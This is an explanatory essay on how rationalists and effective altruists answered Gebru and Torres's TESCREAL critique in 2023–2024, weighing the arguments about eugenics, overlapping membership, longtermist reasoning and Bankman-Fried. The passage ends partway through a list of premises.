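# How rationalists and effective altruists answered the TESCREAL critique, 2023–2024

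## What the TESCREAL label claims

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023 in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They hold that the seven form one "bundle" of overlapping ideologies that descends from twentieth-century eugenics and drives the race to build AGI. Many of the people given the label reject it. They made much of their case on LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and around which the rationalist community grew up, and on the EA Forum, where effective altruists debate their ideas and priorities.

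Gebru works on algorithmic bias. She co-founded Black in AI and later started DAIR, a research institute she intends as a counterweight to large technology companies. By her own account, she lost an earlier job for raising concerns about language models. Torres published a book defending the general idea of longtermism and identified as a longtermist until about 2019. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between the two in 2023, Torres attributed the change of mind to reading scholars who were not white men, finding the philosophical arguments for longtermism weaker than expected, and learning how often violent movements of the past had combined a utopian goal with broadly utilitarian reasoning about means.

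While drafting a paper on the ideas behind AGI, Gebru and Torres had to repeat the same list of affiliations for almost every central figure they introduced. Torres therefore made an acronym from the movements' initials, in roughly the order in which the movements appeared.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically, for instance to gain much longer lives, greater intelligence or new senses.
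- Extropianism, now mostly defunct, was the first organised transhumanist movement; it formed around Max More's Extropy Institute in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technological change will one day outrun human understanding, perhaps because a self-improving AI sets off an "intelligence explosion", and that this "singularity" will open the way to a far better world.
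- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it, is the hope that humans will merge with technology, spread through space and eventually re-engineer the universe itself.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's writings, whose members try to reason more accurately; it does not mean belief in reason in general.
- Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.
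- Longtermism, which grew out of EA, is the view that effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

### Four reasons for one label

Torres set out the case for treating the seven movements as one in a Twitter thread on 13 March 2023. Torres gave four reasons: the movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics, their memberships overlap, they share a techno-utopian vision of the future, and they have great influence on AI. Most of the supporting evidence is in Torres's articles that year for the news site Truthdig and in the conversation with Gebru.

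Torres traces the bundle's descent from eugenics through transhumanism, which Torres calls its backbone. First-wave eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by getting people with traits they valued to have more children and others to have fewer. Genetic engineering later made it possible to alter people directly, and Torres places modern transhumanism in this second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley links eugenics and transhumanism, as an early transhumanist who was also president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres classes transhumanism as liberal eugenics, which relies on parents' voluntary choices about selection or enhancement, whereas the older programmes relied on state coercion. On this account, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variants of transhumanism, and rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism grew up among its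 adherents, so all seven movements descend from eugenics.

Torres also offers evidence that the old attitudes survived. The best-known example is an email that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. He wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites" and used a racial slur. Torres found the email in 2022 and wrote about it in January 2023 in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. By then Bostrom had heard that someone was going through the archive and had published an apology. He called the slur repulsive, but left it to others to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups.

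Torres had meant the email only as background to Bostrom's later work. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among existential risks, which he defined as risks of human extinction or of a permanently and greatly diminished future. He wrote that if intellectually gifted people went on having fewer children than others, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile" species. In 2017 he and his colleague Anders Sandberg repeated that IQ and fertility correlate negatively in many societies. They cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s, one of which attributed the correlation partly to non-white people's lower average test scores and larger families. In another chapter, Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu took data linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Charles Murray and Richard Herrnstein. Torres quotes Bostrom's statement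 that racism is unacceptable, and a transhumanist FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, that rejects the racial and class assumptions of the old eugenics. Torres thinks the evidence contradicts both the statement and the FAQ.

Bostrom is again the main example of overlapping membership. He took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, knows Goertzel well, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were Extropians too. Gebru put the point more bluntly, saying that these people "all go to the same conferences". In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, June 2023), Torres compared the seven movements to towns that have grown into one another until no clear border remains. Torres also defined "TESCREAList" twice, first as someone who endorses most or all of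 the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of its ideologies. Torres's examples were Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the EA co-founder William MacAskill, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the EA donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed.

The shared vision is of a future in which technology brings abundance, defeats death and lets a "post-human" civilisation of trillions spread among the stars. Torres says it appeals to longtermists largely because of the number of future lives involved. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵⁸ digital people living in simulated worlds, whereas about 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today. Given even a 1% chance of 10⁵² such lives, Bostrom wrote, cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a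 billion present lives. That comparison implies 10²⁰ lives, but the figures multiply out to 10³⁰. Torres fears that someone who takes such sums seriously could justify almost anything in the name of that future.

Torres also uses this vision to justify putting people who disagree fiercely about AI under one label. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky expect AGI to kill everyone if companies build it under conditions anything like today's. "Accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, think that outcome very unlikely and want to press ahead. Torres thinks the two camps disagree about the probability of catastrophe but hardly at all about the future they hope for. Torres repeated the point in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), saying that family disputes "can be vicious" but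 that the parties share almost everything else.

As evidence of the ideologies' influence, the critics cite the people who promoted and funded AGI. Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, invested early in DeepMind, the AGI company that Google later bought. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru named Musk and Peter Thiel as backers too. Musk, Altman, Thiel and others then started OpenAI. Gebru says that people who found OpenAI insufficiently committed to effective altruism left to found Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars from billionaires in the TESCREAL bundle, most of it from Bankman-Fried. She says the same people repeatedly warn of an apocalypse and then set up another company to prevent it. Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but considers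 the ideology an equally necessary part of the explanation.

### The First Monday paper

In April 2024, the journal *First Monday* published the paper for which Gebru and Torres had needed the acronym, with the subtitle "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, they argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. In their view, racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism therefore remain widespread in the movement to build it. They also say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the movement evade accountability.

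The paper draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and their funding, and scholarship about eugenics and transhumanism, according to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Its four headings differ slightly from those of the 2023 thread. One heading now covers both descent and overlapping membership. Another presents the techno-utopian vision as an eschatology, an account of humanity's final fate that includes both a paradise and a doom. Discriminatory attitudes now have their own heading, which cites support for Murray's work and traces the preoccupation with IQ back to first-wave eugenicists. The heading on influence remains, and it lists current and former billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

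Much of the argument is about engineering. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* notes that AGI has no agreed definition; OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An engineer can test a tool against a stated task and say where people should not use it. Nobody can design such tests for a system with no stated limits, so Gebru and Torres call these systems "unscoped" and therefore unsafe. They argue that scale makes the problem worse, because builders are less likely to document or understand enormous datasets. The environmental damage also falls disproportionately on the marginalised groups that unsafe outputs harm most.

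According to the critique, if the danger that matters most is a future superintelligence, a company building towards one can use talk of safety to present itself as a guardian of humanity, while the harm its present products do gets less attention. Gebru had given examples in the Truthdig conversation. Kenyan workers filtered ChatGPT's outputs, and one of them said that five months of the work had left him in such a state that he lost his family. When CNN asked the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called them, in her words, "minuscule compared to his". The paper adds that companies escape responsibility by describing their systems as if they were human.

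Gebru and Torres claim that the TESCREAL ideologies drive the race to build AGI. They do not claim that everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and they accept that many may not realise how close they are to them. They advise researchers to stop trying to build an "everything system" and instead build well-defined systems for particular tasks, which engineers can test. Other scholars have since built on this thesis. *Whose Safety?* (2026) combines it with the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter to argue that the humanity AI safety aims to save leaves out Black and marginalised people.

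### From the first essays to Brennan's reply

The dispute began before the acronym was coined. In 2021, Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, published two essays against longtermism. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in July, described longtermism as a "secular religion" that justifies the preferences of elites. The second essay, *Against longtermism*, published in Aeon, called it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

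Members of the EA Forum discussed the July essay in a thread titled *Phil Torres’ article*. Several accused Torres of misrepresentation. One pointed out that the essay opens with Tallinn saying that climate change is not an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", and that two paragraphs later Torres asks why Tallinn thinks it isn't one. Olle Häggström, a scholar of existential risk, complained that Torres repeatedly cited him in a way that made him look like an opponent of longtermism. But MacAskill and Hilary Greaves had written in a working paper that one can often "simply ignore" the effects of an action over its first hundred or even thousand years, and one member thought that this sentence invited the reading Torres gave it. Another replied that the current version no longer contained the sentence.

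Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, gave the fullest reply in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. She mainly accused Torres of quoting selectively. Torres had quoted Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk priority "one, two, three and four", but had cut the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Torres had also quoted Bostrom's phrase about "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind" without the next sentence, in which he suggests viewing both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Finally, Torres had taken three sentences from a 198-page thesis by the philosopher Nick Beckstead and tied them to white supremacy. The sentences suggest that saving a life in a rich country might do more for future generations than saving one in a poor country. Balwit answered that Beckstead values the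 lives equally, that his claim holds only with all else equal, and that while writing the thesis he was giving thousands of dollars from a graduate student's income to fight global poverty.

In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprinted Balwit's post and answered it passage by passage. Torres described the target as the position that Bostrom and others had articulated, regardless of what any of them privately believed or gave to charity. Torres also wrote that the words "unimaginably bad" played almost no role in Bostrom's thought as a whole, that Beckstead's conclusion followed from his argument, and that Balwit had a conflict of interest because she was defending her employer's ideas.

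A disagreement about what longtermism is underlay the dispute. Balwit had introduced it as the view that future people matter and that present actions affect how their lives go. Torres thought this misleading because the influential versions also count it as a loss when possible people never come to exist. Suppose Joey hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years, while Suzy builds a device that will prevent a million births at the same time. If only total well-being counts, the two acts are equally bad, which Torres found absurd. In *Remarks about longtermism*, another employee of the institute asked why Torres had started from other writers' formulations, when MacAskill had proposed the word in October 2017 and had since discussed several possible definitions.

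The acronym extended the dispute from one movement to seven. By June 2023, three months after the thread, the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* had all used or looked into the word, and *The Washington Spectator* had run an article explaining it. The *First Monday* paper followed in April 2024. That June the writer Ozy Brennan, a sympathiser of the movements, answered with *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in the magazine *Asterisk*, asking whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything".

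## Does the label describe what these people believe and do?

The answer to Brennan's question depends on what Gebru and Torres mean by calling the seven movements a bundle. They argue that the movements share premises, so that people who disagree in public still take the same things for granted. They also argue that the movements share believers, so that someone who accepts one of the seven usually accepts the rest, and that they share a history, in which the same people founded, funded and joined one movement after another. An objection to one of these claims often doesn't affect the other two.

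### Premises, beliefs and history

Brennan accepts that these people share premises. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who push for delay are to blame for the deaths of sick and starving people whom AI could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on little, though a medieval peasant would notice that both parties want citizens to vote for their leaders, criticise them freely and live under the same laws. The peasant would need the term "liberal democracy" to make sense of this, and Brennan thinks "TESCREALism" can help a confused outsider in the same way.

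Brennan accuses Torres of mistaking the premises behind a conversation for a "monolithic ideology", and of acting as if everyone who believes one of the seven ideas believes all the others. This is like inferring an American's view on taxes from his belief in liberal democracy. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and reject both transhumanism and extropianism. Many people in the technology industry, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies.

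The sociologist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh had gone further in a June 2023 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. They argued that the seven philosophies have tenets that contradict one another, and that each has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They called the label a conspiracy framework because its users link these ideas to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics, then blame a network of Silicon Valley elites. Hughes and Sennesh wrote from the left and shared some of the critics' complaints. They wanted a "Left futurism", and feared that wholesale condemnation would discourage people from thinking about new technologies when they most needed to.

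If the tenets do conflict, few people can consistently believe all seven, which seriously weakens the claim about believers. Such a conflict matters less for the claim about premises, since Yudkowsky and Andreessen also contradict each other and Brennan still finds the label useful for them. It barely weakens the claim about history, because movements with common founders often disagree about doctrine.

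On the EA Forum, one reader thought the charge of conspiracy theory was itself in bad faith. This reader considered the inclusion of cosmism a stretch, but thought the links between the other movements were obvious and that all the labels would fit Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The reader saw putting people in an unflattering category as ordinary political point-scoring, and claimed that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* has a whole chapter on enhancing human intelligence through selective breeding, later changing this to genetic selection. Others replied that the chapter covers five possible routes to superintelligence, including biological enhancement, and that selective breeding gets a single paragraph, in which Bostrom sets it aside as slow and politically difficult. The member who had posted the link complained that Hughes and Sennesh assumed every longtermist holds the strongest version of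 the view and has no doubts about it.

The reader was wrong about the book but correctly objected to the word "conspiracy". A conspiracy theory claims that people are coordinating in secret, and Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published papers, an archived mailing list, investments and conferences.

Cosmism is the weakest part of the list. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked in a December 2024 podcast interview, *The deep lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka TBC episode*, that he had "never in my life met a cosmist" but was apparently great friends with them. Few people know more rationalists than he does, so this is decent evidence that few rationalists are cosmists. It is weaker evidence about the history, because the critics' main example of a cosmist is Goertzel, who was an Extropian, as was Yudkowsky. Lighthaven, which the interview is about, also hosts rationalist, effective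 altruist and longtermist events, so people from at least those three movements do meet.

Some people who use the acronym have stretched the history further than Gebru and Torres, who coined it. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross suggested that Russian Cosmism helped produce the American transhumanism of the 1990s. A LessWrong reader replied that there was no evidence for this and that the Russian movement had developed separately, in nineteenth-century Orthodox culture. The correction does little to weaken Gebru and Torres's argument, because by "Cosmism" they mean Goertzel's modern version.

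Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on machine intelligence, raised a more general historical objection in 2026. He told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account was "highly polemical" and ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses the complaint about tone but not the one about omissions. The omissions matter more, because a list of transhumanists who founded or funded AGI companies shows only that the ideology was present at the start. To show that it drove the race, a historian would also have to look at the researchers and investors who had other reasons for joining.

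### Who counts as a TESCREAList

Torres denies ever making the inference that Brennan describes. In a "TESCREAL FAQ", Torres wrote that identifying with one or more letters of the acronym does not make someone a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, and have no interest in AGI or longtermism, "would not count", Torres said.

The forum reader who pointed out the FAQ had followed Torres's work for some time and still thought Brennan's description was accurate. The reader said Torres was now trying to avoid a misuse of the label that had been common before. The reader had no quotations to hand and admitted they might be misremembering.

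Torres's earlier writing partly supports the reader's view. The FAQ fits Torres's stricter definition of a TESCREAList but is hard to reconcile with the looser one, which requires only links to more than one of the ideologies. An effective altruist who gives only to malaria charities but spends her evenings on LessWrong would meet the looser definition. Torres also wrote in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* of now preferring "TESCREALism" to "longtermism". Replacing the name of one movement with a name for seven makes it easy to extend an objection from that one to the other six.

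Torres did something similar in an earlier essay against longtermism, acknowledging that some longtermists say they are not utilitarians but calling this mostly "a smoke-and-mirrors act". A forum member could therefore defend Torres by saying, correctly, that Torres had never called all longtermists utilitarians, but a longtermist who wasn't a utilitarian would still have had reason to feel misdescribed.

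In October 2023 the writer R. U. Sirius, long associated with transhumanism, interviewed Torres for the magazine *Mindplex* and asked whether many people accept the whole bundle. He said his own response to people who took such ideas too seriously had always been "are you for real?" He assumed his readers knew about transhumanism and the singularity, but was less sure they knew about rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. That suggests the older and newer parts of the acronym had partly separate audiences. An effective altruist with less than two years in the movement said the acronym was foreign to everyone they knew in Washington, but added that they seldom met people in AI safety, the group the critics mostly have in mind.

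According to a survey figure cited in 2023, 72% of effective altruists were on the left or centre-left. This is evidence against treating the movement as a branch of the right, as readers might after Torres, in Truthdig, mentioned a *Washington Spectator* article whose headline linked the ideologies to "Silicon Valley's Rightward Turn". It is less of a problem for Gebru and Torres's critique, which concerns a small number of influential people and their money. A billionaire donor's politics may differ from those of a typical member.

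Being on the left doesn't rule out transhumanism either. One forum reader gave the example of the Culture novels by Iain M. Banks, an avowed socialist. In them, benevolent AIs run a socialist society whose citizens routinely use genetic modification and change sex at least once in their lives. Testing the claim about believers would require a survey asking people who put AI risk first whether they also want radical human enhancement, space settlement and digital minds, rather than whether they are on the left or right.

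### Thought experiments and conduct

The label may describe a real set of beliefs, at least among some influential people. Torres also says that these beliefs are dangerous. According to Brennan, Torres's main evidence is that these people like disturbing thought experiments. Besides Bostrom's calculations about tiny reductions in existential risk, Torres cites Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person than to let more people than there are atoms in the universe each get a speck of dust in the eye. Effective altruists have also discussed whether it might be right to work for an "evil" organisation and donate the salary.

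Brennan thinks Torres may really be objecting to analytic moral philosophy, which is full of such hypothetical cases. Philosophers ask whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building to find where principles and intuitions conflict, but they rarely live by the results. Brennan cites studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel in which professional ethicists mostly ignored the findings of their own field. But Brennan also says that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some of their conclusions, and that this is the source of the danger. If so, comparing them with other philosophers offers little reassurance, and whether the label fits has to be decided by their conduct.

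Brennan finds little in that conduct to worry about. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has consistently advised people against taking harmful jobs. Torres's example of an evil employer is the trading firm Jane Street. Brennan considers the firm useless at worst, and thinks its salaries might as well go to people who will spend them on medicine for poor children. One forum reader who liked the essay was less sure, because high-frequency trading adds liquidity to markets but may also destabilise them and concentrate wealth. This reader put the chance that Jane Street does net harm at between 5% and 30%.

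Bostrom's argument about minute reductions in risk is an example of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a large and certain harm. Such reasoning would require, for example, killing four people to lower the risk of extinction by an infinitesimal amount. Brennan says that philosophers in these movements generally treat this as a paradox and look for a way out. "A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values", by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is one example. People who worry about AI do not usually need such an argument, because they tend to think that advanced AI will arrive well before 2100 and could easily go wrong. Brennan knows of no significant number of people who put the chance of this at one in a billion and still rearranged their lives.

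Members use the phrase "getting off the crazy train" for deciding to stop following an argument before it leads somewhere terrible. Brennan justifies stopping on the grounds that human reasoning is fallible, rather than on squeamishness. If someone concludes that a genocide is justified because it slightly lowers the risk of extinction, they are far more likely to have made a mistake than to have found a justified genocide. It is harder to say where to stop. Some people accept the case for worrying about AI but deny that a larger population of worse-off people can be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets. Brennan admits that they cannot state a principle for these choices, and that everyone wants to change the subject when it comes up.

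This fairly describes how most of them live. It is less reassuring about the exceptions, because a movement that cannot say when to stop following an argument has little to tell a member who follows one too far.

Brennan also cites spending as evidence of moderation. Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, supports charities for people alive now as well as work on the long-term future. It does so because of diminishing returns. Even if the future matters overwhelmingly, the easy ways of improving it may run out, and then the next dollar does more good helping people now. Much of what helps in the short run also helps later, since a healthy and educated population is better able to deal with whatever comes.

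Brennan then lists activities that Torres disapproves of, such as fundraising, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists, and observes that every social movement does these things. The list leaves out founding and funding companies to build AGI, which is the conduct that matters most to Gebru and Torres. Defending effective altruists' donations to malaria charities does not address that criticism.

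Brennan also applies the question of sacrifice to Torres's own position. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but condemns Yudkowsky for backing a hypothetical treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that develop AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce Torres's moratorium without some threat of force, and calls Torres's silence about enforcement a lack of intellectual honesty. Brennan adds that governments have weighed nuclear risk against other dangers since 1945, as NATO did when it helped Ukraine.

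There is a tension here, though not quite a contradiction, because Torres could favour a moratorium backed only by sanctions or hardware controls and accept that some countries would cheat. Torres would then have to say how much cheating is tolerable, just as Yudkowsky has to say how much risk of war is tolerable.

Torres has also written that humanity should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96% now, and that many disabled people would die without technology. Brennan allows that Torres may have meant slowing or halting only the most dangerous technologies, a position Brennan attributes to Bostrom. These objections are reasons not to adopt Torres's alternative, but they have no bearing on whether the seven movements are dangerous.

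### Climate change and the weight of future people

Torres fears that longtermists will neglect climate change. Brennan answers that longtermism, if anything, makes it more important, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that climate change has a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that comes to 8 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Brennan thinks that non-longtermists should perhaps give climate change somewhat more priority on these grounds, and that longtermists should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other threats are more likely to end humanity. Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

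That is right when both dangers are risks of extinction. Suppose AI has a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone. The expected deaths are then 80 million, ten times the figure for climate change. Adding a trillion future people multiplies both figures by 126, so the ratio stays at ten to one.

But most of the harm that people fear from climate change falls short of extinction, and there the philosophy does matter. Suppose warming will certainly kill 100 million people over time without ending humanity or making later generations smaller. If only people alive today count, the expected loss from extinction is 8 million lives, less than a twelfth of the deaths from warming. If the trillion future people count too, the expected loss from extinction rises to about 1 billion lives, ten times the deaths from warming. Both sides could therefore agree on every fact about the climate and still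 spend their money differently, which is what Torres worries about.

### Bankman-Fried and the risks of AI

Some of the sharpest objections to Brennan's defence came from forum members. Brennan had written that every large movement contains people who do evil, and that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. One reader replied that Bankman-Fried was an influential and respected figure in the movement who committed one of the largest frauds in history, and that he would probably not have done so if effective altruism had not existed. The reader did not believe in the singularity, but pointed out that some effective altruists do and are trying to build what they expect to be a god-like AI. The reader argued that if those people are extremists or have bad values, the damage could be permanent.

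One reply was that Bankman-Fried committed fraud for the same reasons as other fraudsters, including overconfidence and the weak controls in the cryptocurrency business. Effective altruism might have exposed him to temptation, but his psychology did not look very different from Bernard Madoff's. Another member argued that "extremist" usually means someone willing to do highly antisocial things for an ideology. This member considered founding a company to give away its profits extreme but not antisocial, and did not think the fraud, which was antisocial, came from careful calculation. In the last months, Bankman-Fried seemed to be making long-term investments that he could not easily sell. These made bankruptcy more likely and lowered the expected return even for someone indifferent to risk, so on this view he was acting against his ideology.

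These replies weaken the claim that Bankman-Fried reasoned his way to fraud from effective altruist principles, but the ideology may still have played a smaller role. A person can take reckless risks for a cause and also calculate badly, and even by the first reply's account, the cause may have put him in a position to do so much harm. The condemnation came afterwards, so it shows what other effective altruists thought of the fraud but little about what motivated Bankman-Fried.

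In the forum's discussion of Hughes and Sennesh's essay, another member found a problem in the philosophy itself. Many effective altruists believe that creating happy people is good, and that a large enough gain can override the rule against killing. Together these views imply that killing people and replacing them with happier ones would be right in some imaginary cases. The member could think of almost no realistic case in which the views would justify murder, and noted that some effective altruists reject the first view. But decisions about AI have a similar structure. Going ahead with advanced AI might kill everyone alive, but if it is delayed, humanity might never develop it, perhaps because a nuclear war destroys industrial civilisation and the survivors lack the easily reached fossil fuels to rebuild it. A very large future population, including digital minds, would then never exist.

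How much future people count can change whether it seems better to go ahead with AI or wait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going ahead now has a 1% chance of killing everyone, while waiting would remove this danger but has a 2% chance of losing a larger future of a trillion people. If only living people count, going ahead causes 80 million expected deaths and waiting causes none, leaving aside any benefits AI would bring them. If future people count equally, going ahead loses about 10 billion expected lives and waiting loses 20 billion, so the calculation favours going ahead. If waiting had only a 0.5% chance of losing that future, the calculation would favour waiting again.

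The same philosophy can therefore support Yudkowsky's pause or a race to build AGI, depending on the probabilities someone assigns. The member who raised the problem doubted that AI would kill everyone, but thought too many people in the field were worried for anyone to ignore the possibility. This member agreed that Torres and Gebru sometimes said false or misleading things about effective altruists, but thought working on the moral problem was a better use of time than getting upset about what they said.

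## Guilt by association and the eugenics charge

Brennan thinks the label can help a confused outsider, but the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is only a smear. His post *Against TESCREALISM* (2023) begins with a mock argument in which nobody should risk democracy because it belongs to "Demotism", the ideology of rule by the people, which also includes fascism and communism and has killed a great many people. He says that some opponents of democracy really do argue like this, and that people do much the same when they point to ISIS to discredit a moderate branch of Islam. Anyone can group an idea they dislike with several bad ones, so this kind of argument would work against any idea.

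Bentham's Bulldog is right that belonging to a set carries no guilt. But his parallel with fascists, communists and democrats doesn't show that this set is arbitrary. Those groups all claim to speak for the people, whereas Gebru and Torres point to founders, donors and a mailing list that several of the seven movements shared. He also admits that he doesn't know what roughly half of the seven are, so he is not well placed to judge how closely they are connected.

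### Ancestors, friends and donors

*Against TESCREALISM* responds to each of Torres's four reasons for the label. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the claim of descent from eugenics commits the genetic fallacy, which is to judge an idea false or bad because of where it came from. He replies that effective altruism comes from MacAskill and Ord, and its broader ideas from the philosopher Peter Singer, none of whom is a eugenicist. Torres links effective altruism to eugenics through transhumanists who mixed with effective altruists, which he says treats eugenics as if it spread like a virus. By that reasoning, he writes, he would have to be a eugenicist if his great-great-grandfather had been one. He also says that the political philosopher John Rawls supported eugenics, and asks whether everyone should therefore discount all of Rawls's ideas.

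He could have made more of the historical point. If effective altruism owes more to Singer's work on poverty than to the Extropians, then transhumanism is at most one of its sources, and the history Torres gives is incomplete, regardless of what it would imply.

He answers that two movements can share members without sharing faults, so a critic should say what is wrong with each. He applies the same reasoning to donors, objecting to Torres's criticism of Luke Muehlhauser for having worked at an organisation that Peter Thiel funded. By that logic, he says, a gift from Thiel to the Red Cross would make everyone there bad.

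Torres had accused these people of wanting to colonise space, and Bentham's Bulldog asks whom they would be colonising: "The aliens?" He also doubts that wanting a utopia is a fault, and says that many effective altruists don't want the one Torres describes. The writer Brian Tomasik, for example, mainly hopes to prevent extreme suffering and opposes both digital consciousness and the settlement of the universe. Tomasik is a good counterexample to a claim about every effective altruist, but not to a claim about what Bostrom or Musk wants.

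The post is weakest on influence. Torres says that these ideologies are very influential in AI. Bentham's Bulldog replies that Democratic politics are no doubt influential there too, and nobody puts them in the bundle. But Torres claims that people founded and funded AGI companies because they wanted the future these ideologies promise. Democratic politics would be a fair comparison only if they gave someone a reason to build AGI. The Red Cross example has a similar gap. Thiel's donations aren't evidence about the character of the people who accepted them, but they may help to explain which organisations could afford to work on superintelligence, and the critics cite donors for that purpose too.

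Bentham's Bulldog has one more reason for disliking the term, which is that people who use it always seem to be arguing for "something deeply idiotic". His one example is the *Washington Spectator* article, by Dave Troy. This is itself guilt by association, since a word can be useful even if one writer uses it badly. Most of his objections to Troy are sound, though:

- Troy named Bankman-Fried, along with Musk, as a sign of the industry's move to the right. Bankman-Fried had given millions of dollars to Democratic politicians.
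- Troy's evidence that rationalist communities can be cultish was an account of Leverage Research, a group of about 20 people. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to condemning Sarah Lawrence College because a small cult once formed there.
- Troy likened effective altruism to a homeless programme with Ayn Rand in charge. Rand opposed charitable giving, and effective altruists have redirected large sums to the poorest people on earth.
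- Troy said that the movements worry about falling birth rates, on the strength of remarks by Musk, who had once endorsed a book by MacAskill.
- Troy aligned the whole bundle with Vladimir Putin's agenda. Bentham's Bulldog knows of no transhumanist, effective altruist or rationalist who supports Putin, and suspects that Troy got there through Russian Cosmism.

He overstates two points himself. He writes that Google did not fire Gebru but accepted a resignation she had threatened, which is the company's account of a disputed event. He also writes that the "instrumental convergence thesis" shows that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity. The thesis is that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to seek power and resources, and the further steps from there to extinction are still disputed.

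Another forum member applied the genealogical method to the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces what Gebru and Torres say about millenarianism to theological arguments of the early and mid twentieth century about determinism and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. If this history is right, a critic who thinks ancestry discredits transhumanism should worry that it discredits the critique too. But the history doesn't show that Gebru and Torres are wrong, just as transhumanism's link to Julian Huxley doesn't show that transhumanists are wrong.

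### What the eugenics charge says

Brennan wrote an answer to the eugenics charge but cut it from the *Asterisk* essay because it interrupted the flow, and posted it on a blog instead. The essay's readers on the EA Forum therefore debated the charge in the comments. One of them had trouble working out what it was. This reader's best guess was that longtermists are willing to trade one group's lives for another's and had moved money from the global poor to comfortable people who might work on the long-term future, and that those who gained were mostly white while those who lost were mostly not. On this reading, longtermism could favour some genetic groups over others without anyone intending it.

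Another member, commenting on Brennan, thought Torres simply meant transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use genetic engineering, among other things, to give people more desirable abilities, and "eugenics" is one name for that. The first reader then noticed that Torres's FAQ gives the same explanation and retracted the comment. So the FAQ ties the charge to what transhumanists want to do, not to how longtermists spend money.

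Torres and Gebru have said other things elsewhere, however, and the charge is easier to judge as a list of premises:

1. All seven movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics, by way of transhumanism.
2. Human enhancement, which transhumanists favour, is itself a form of eugenics.
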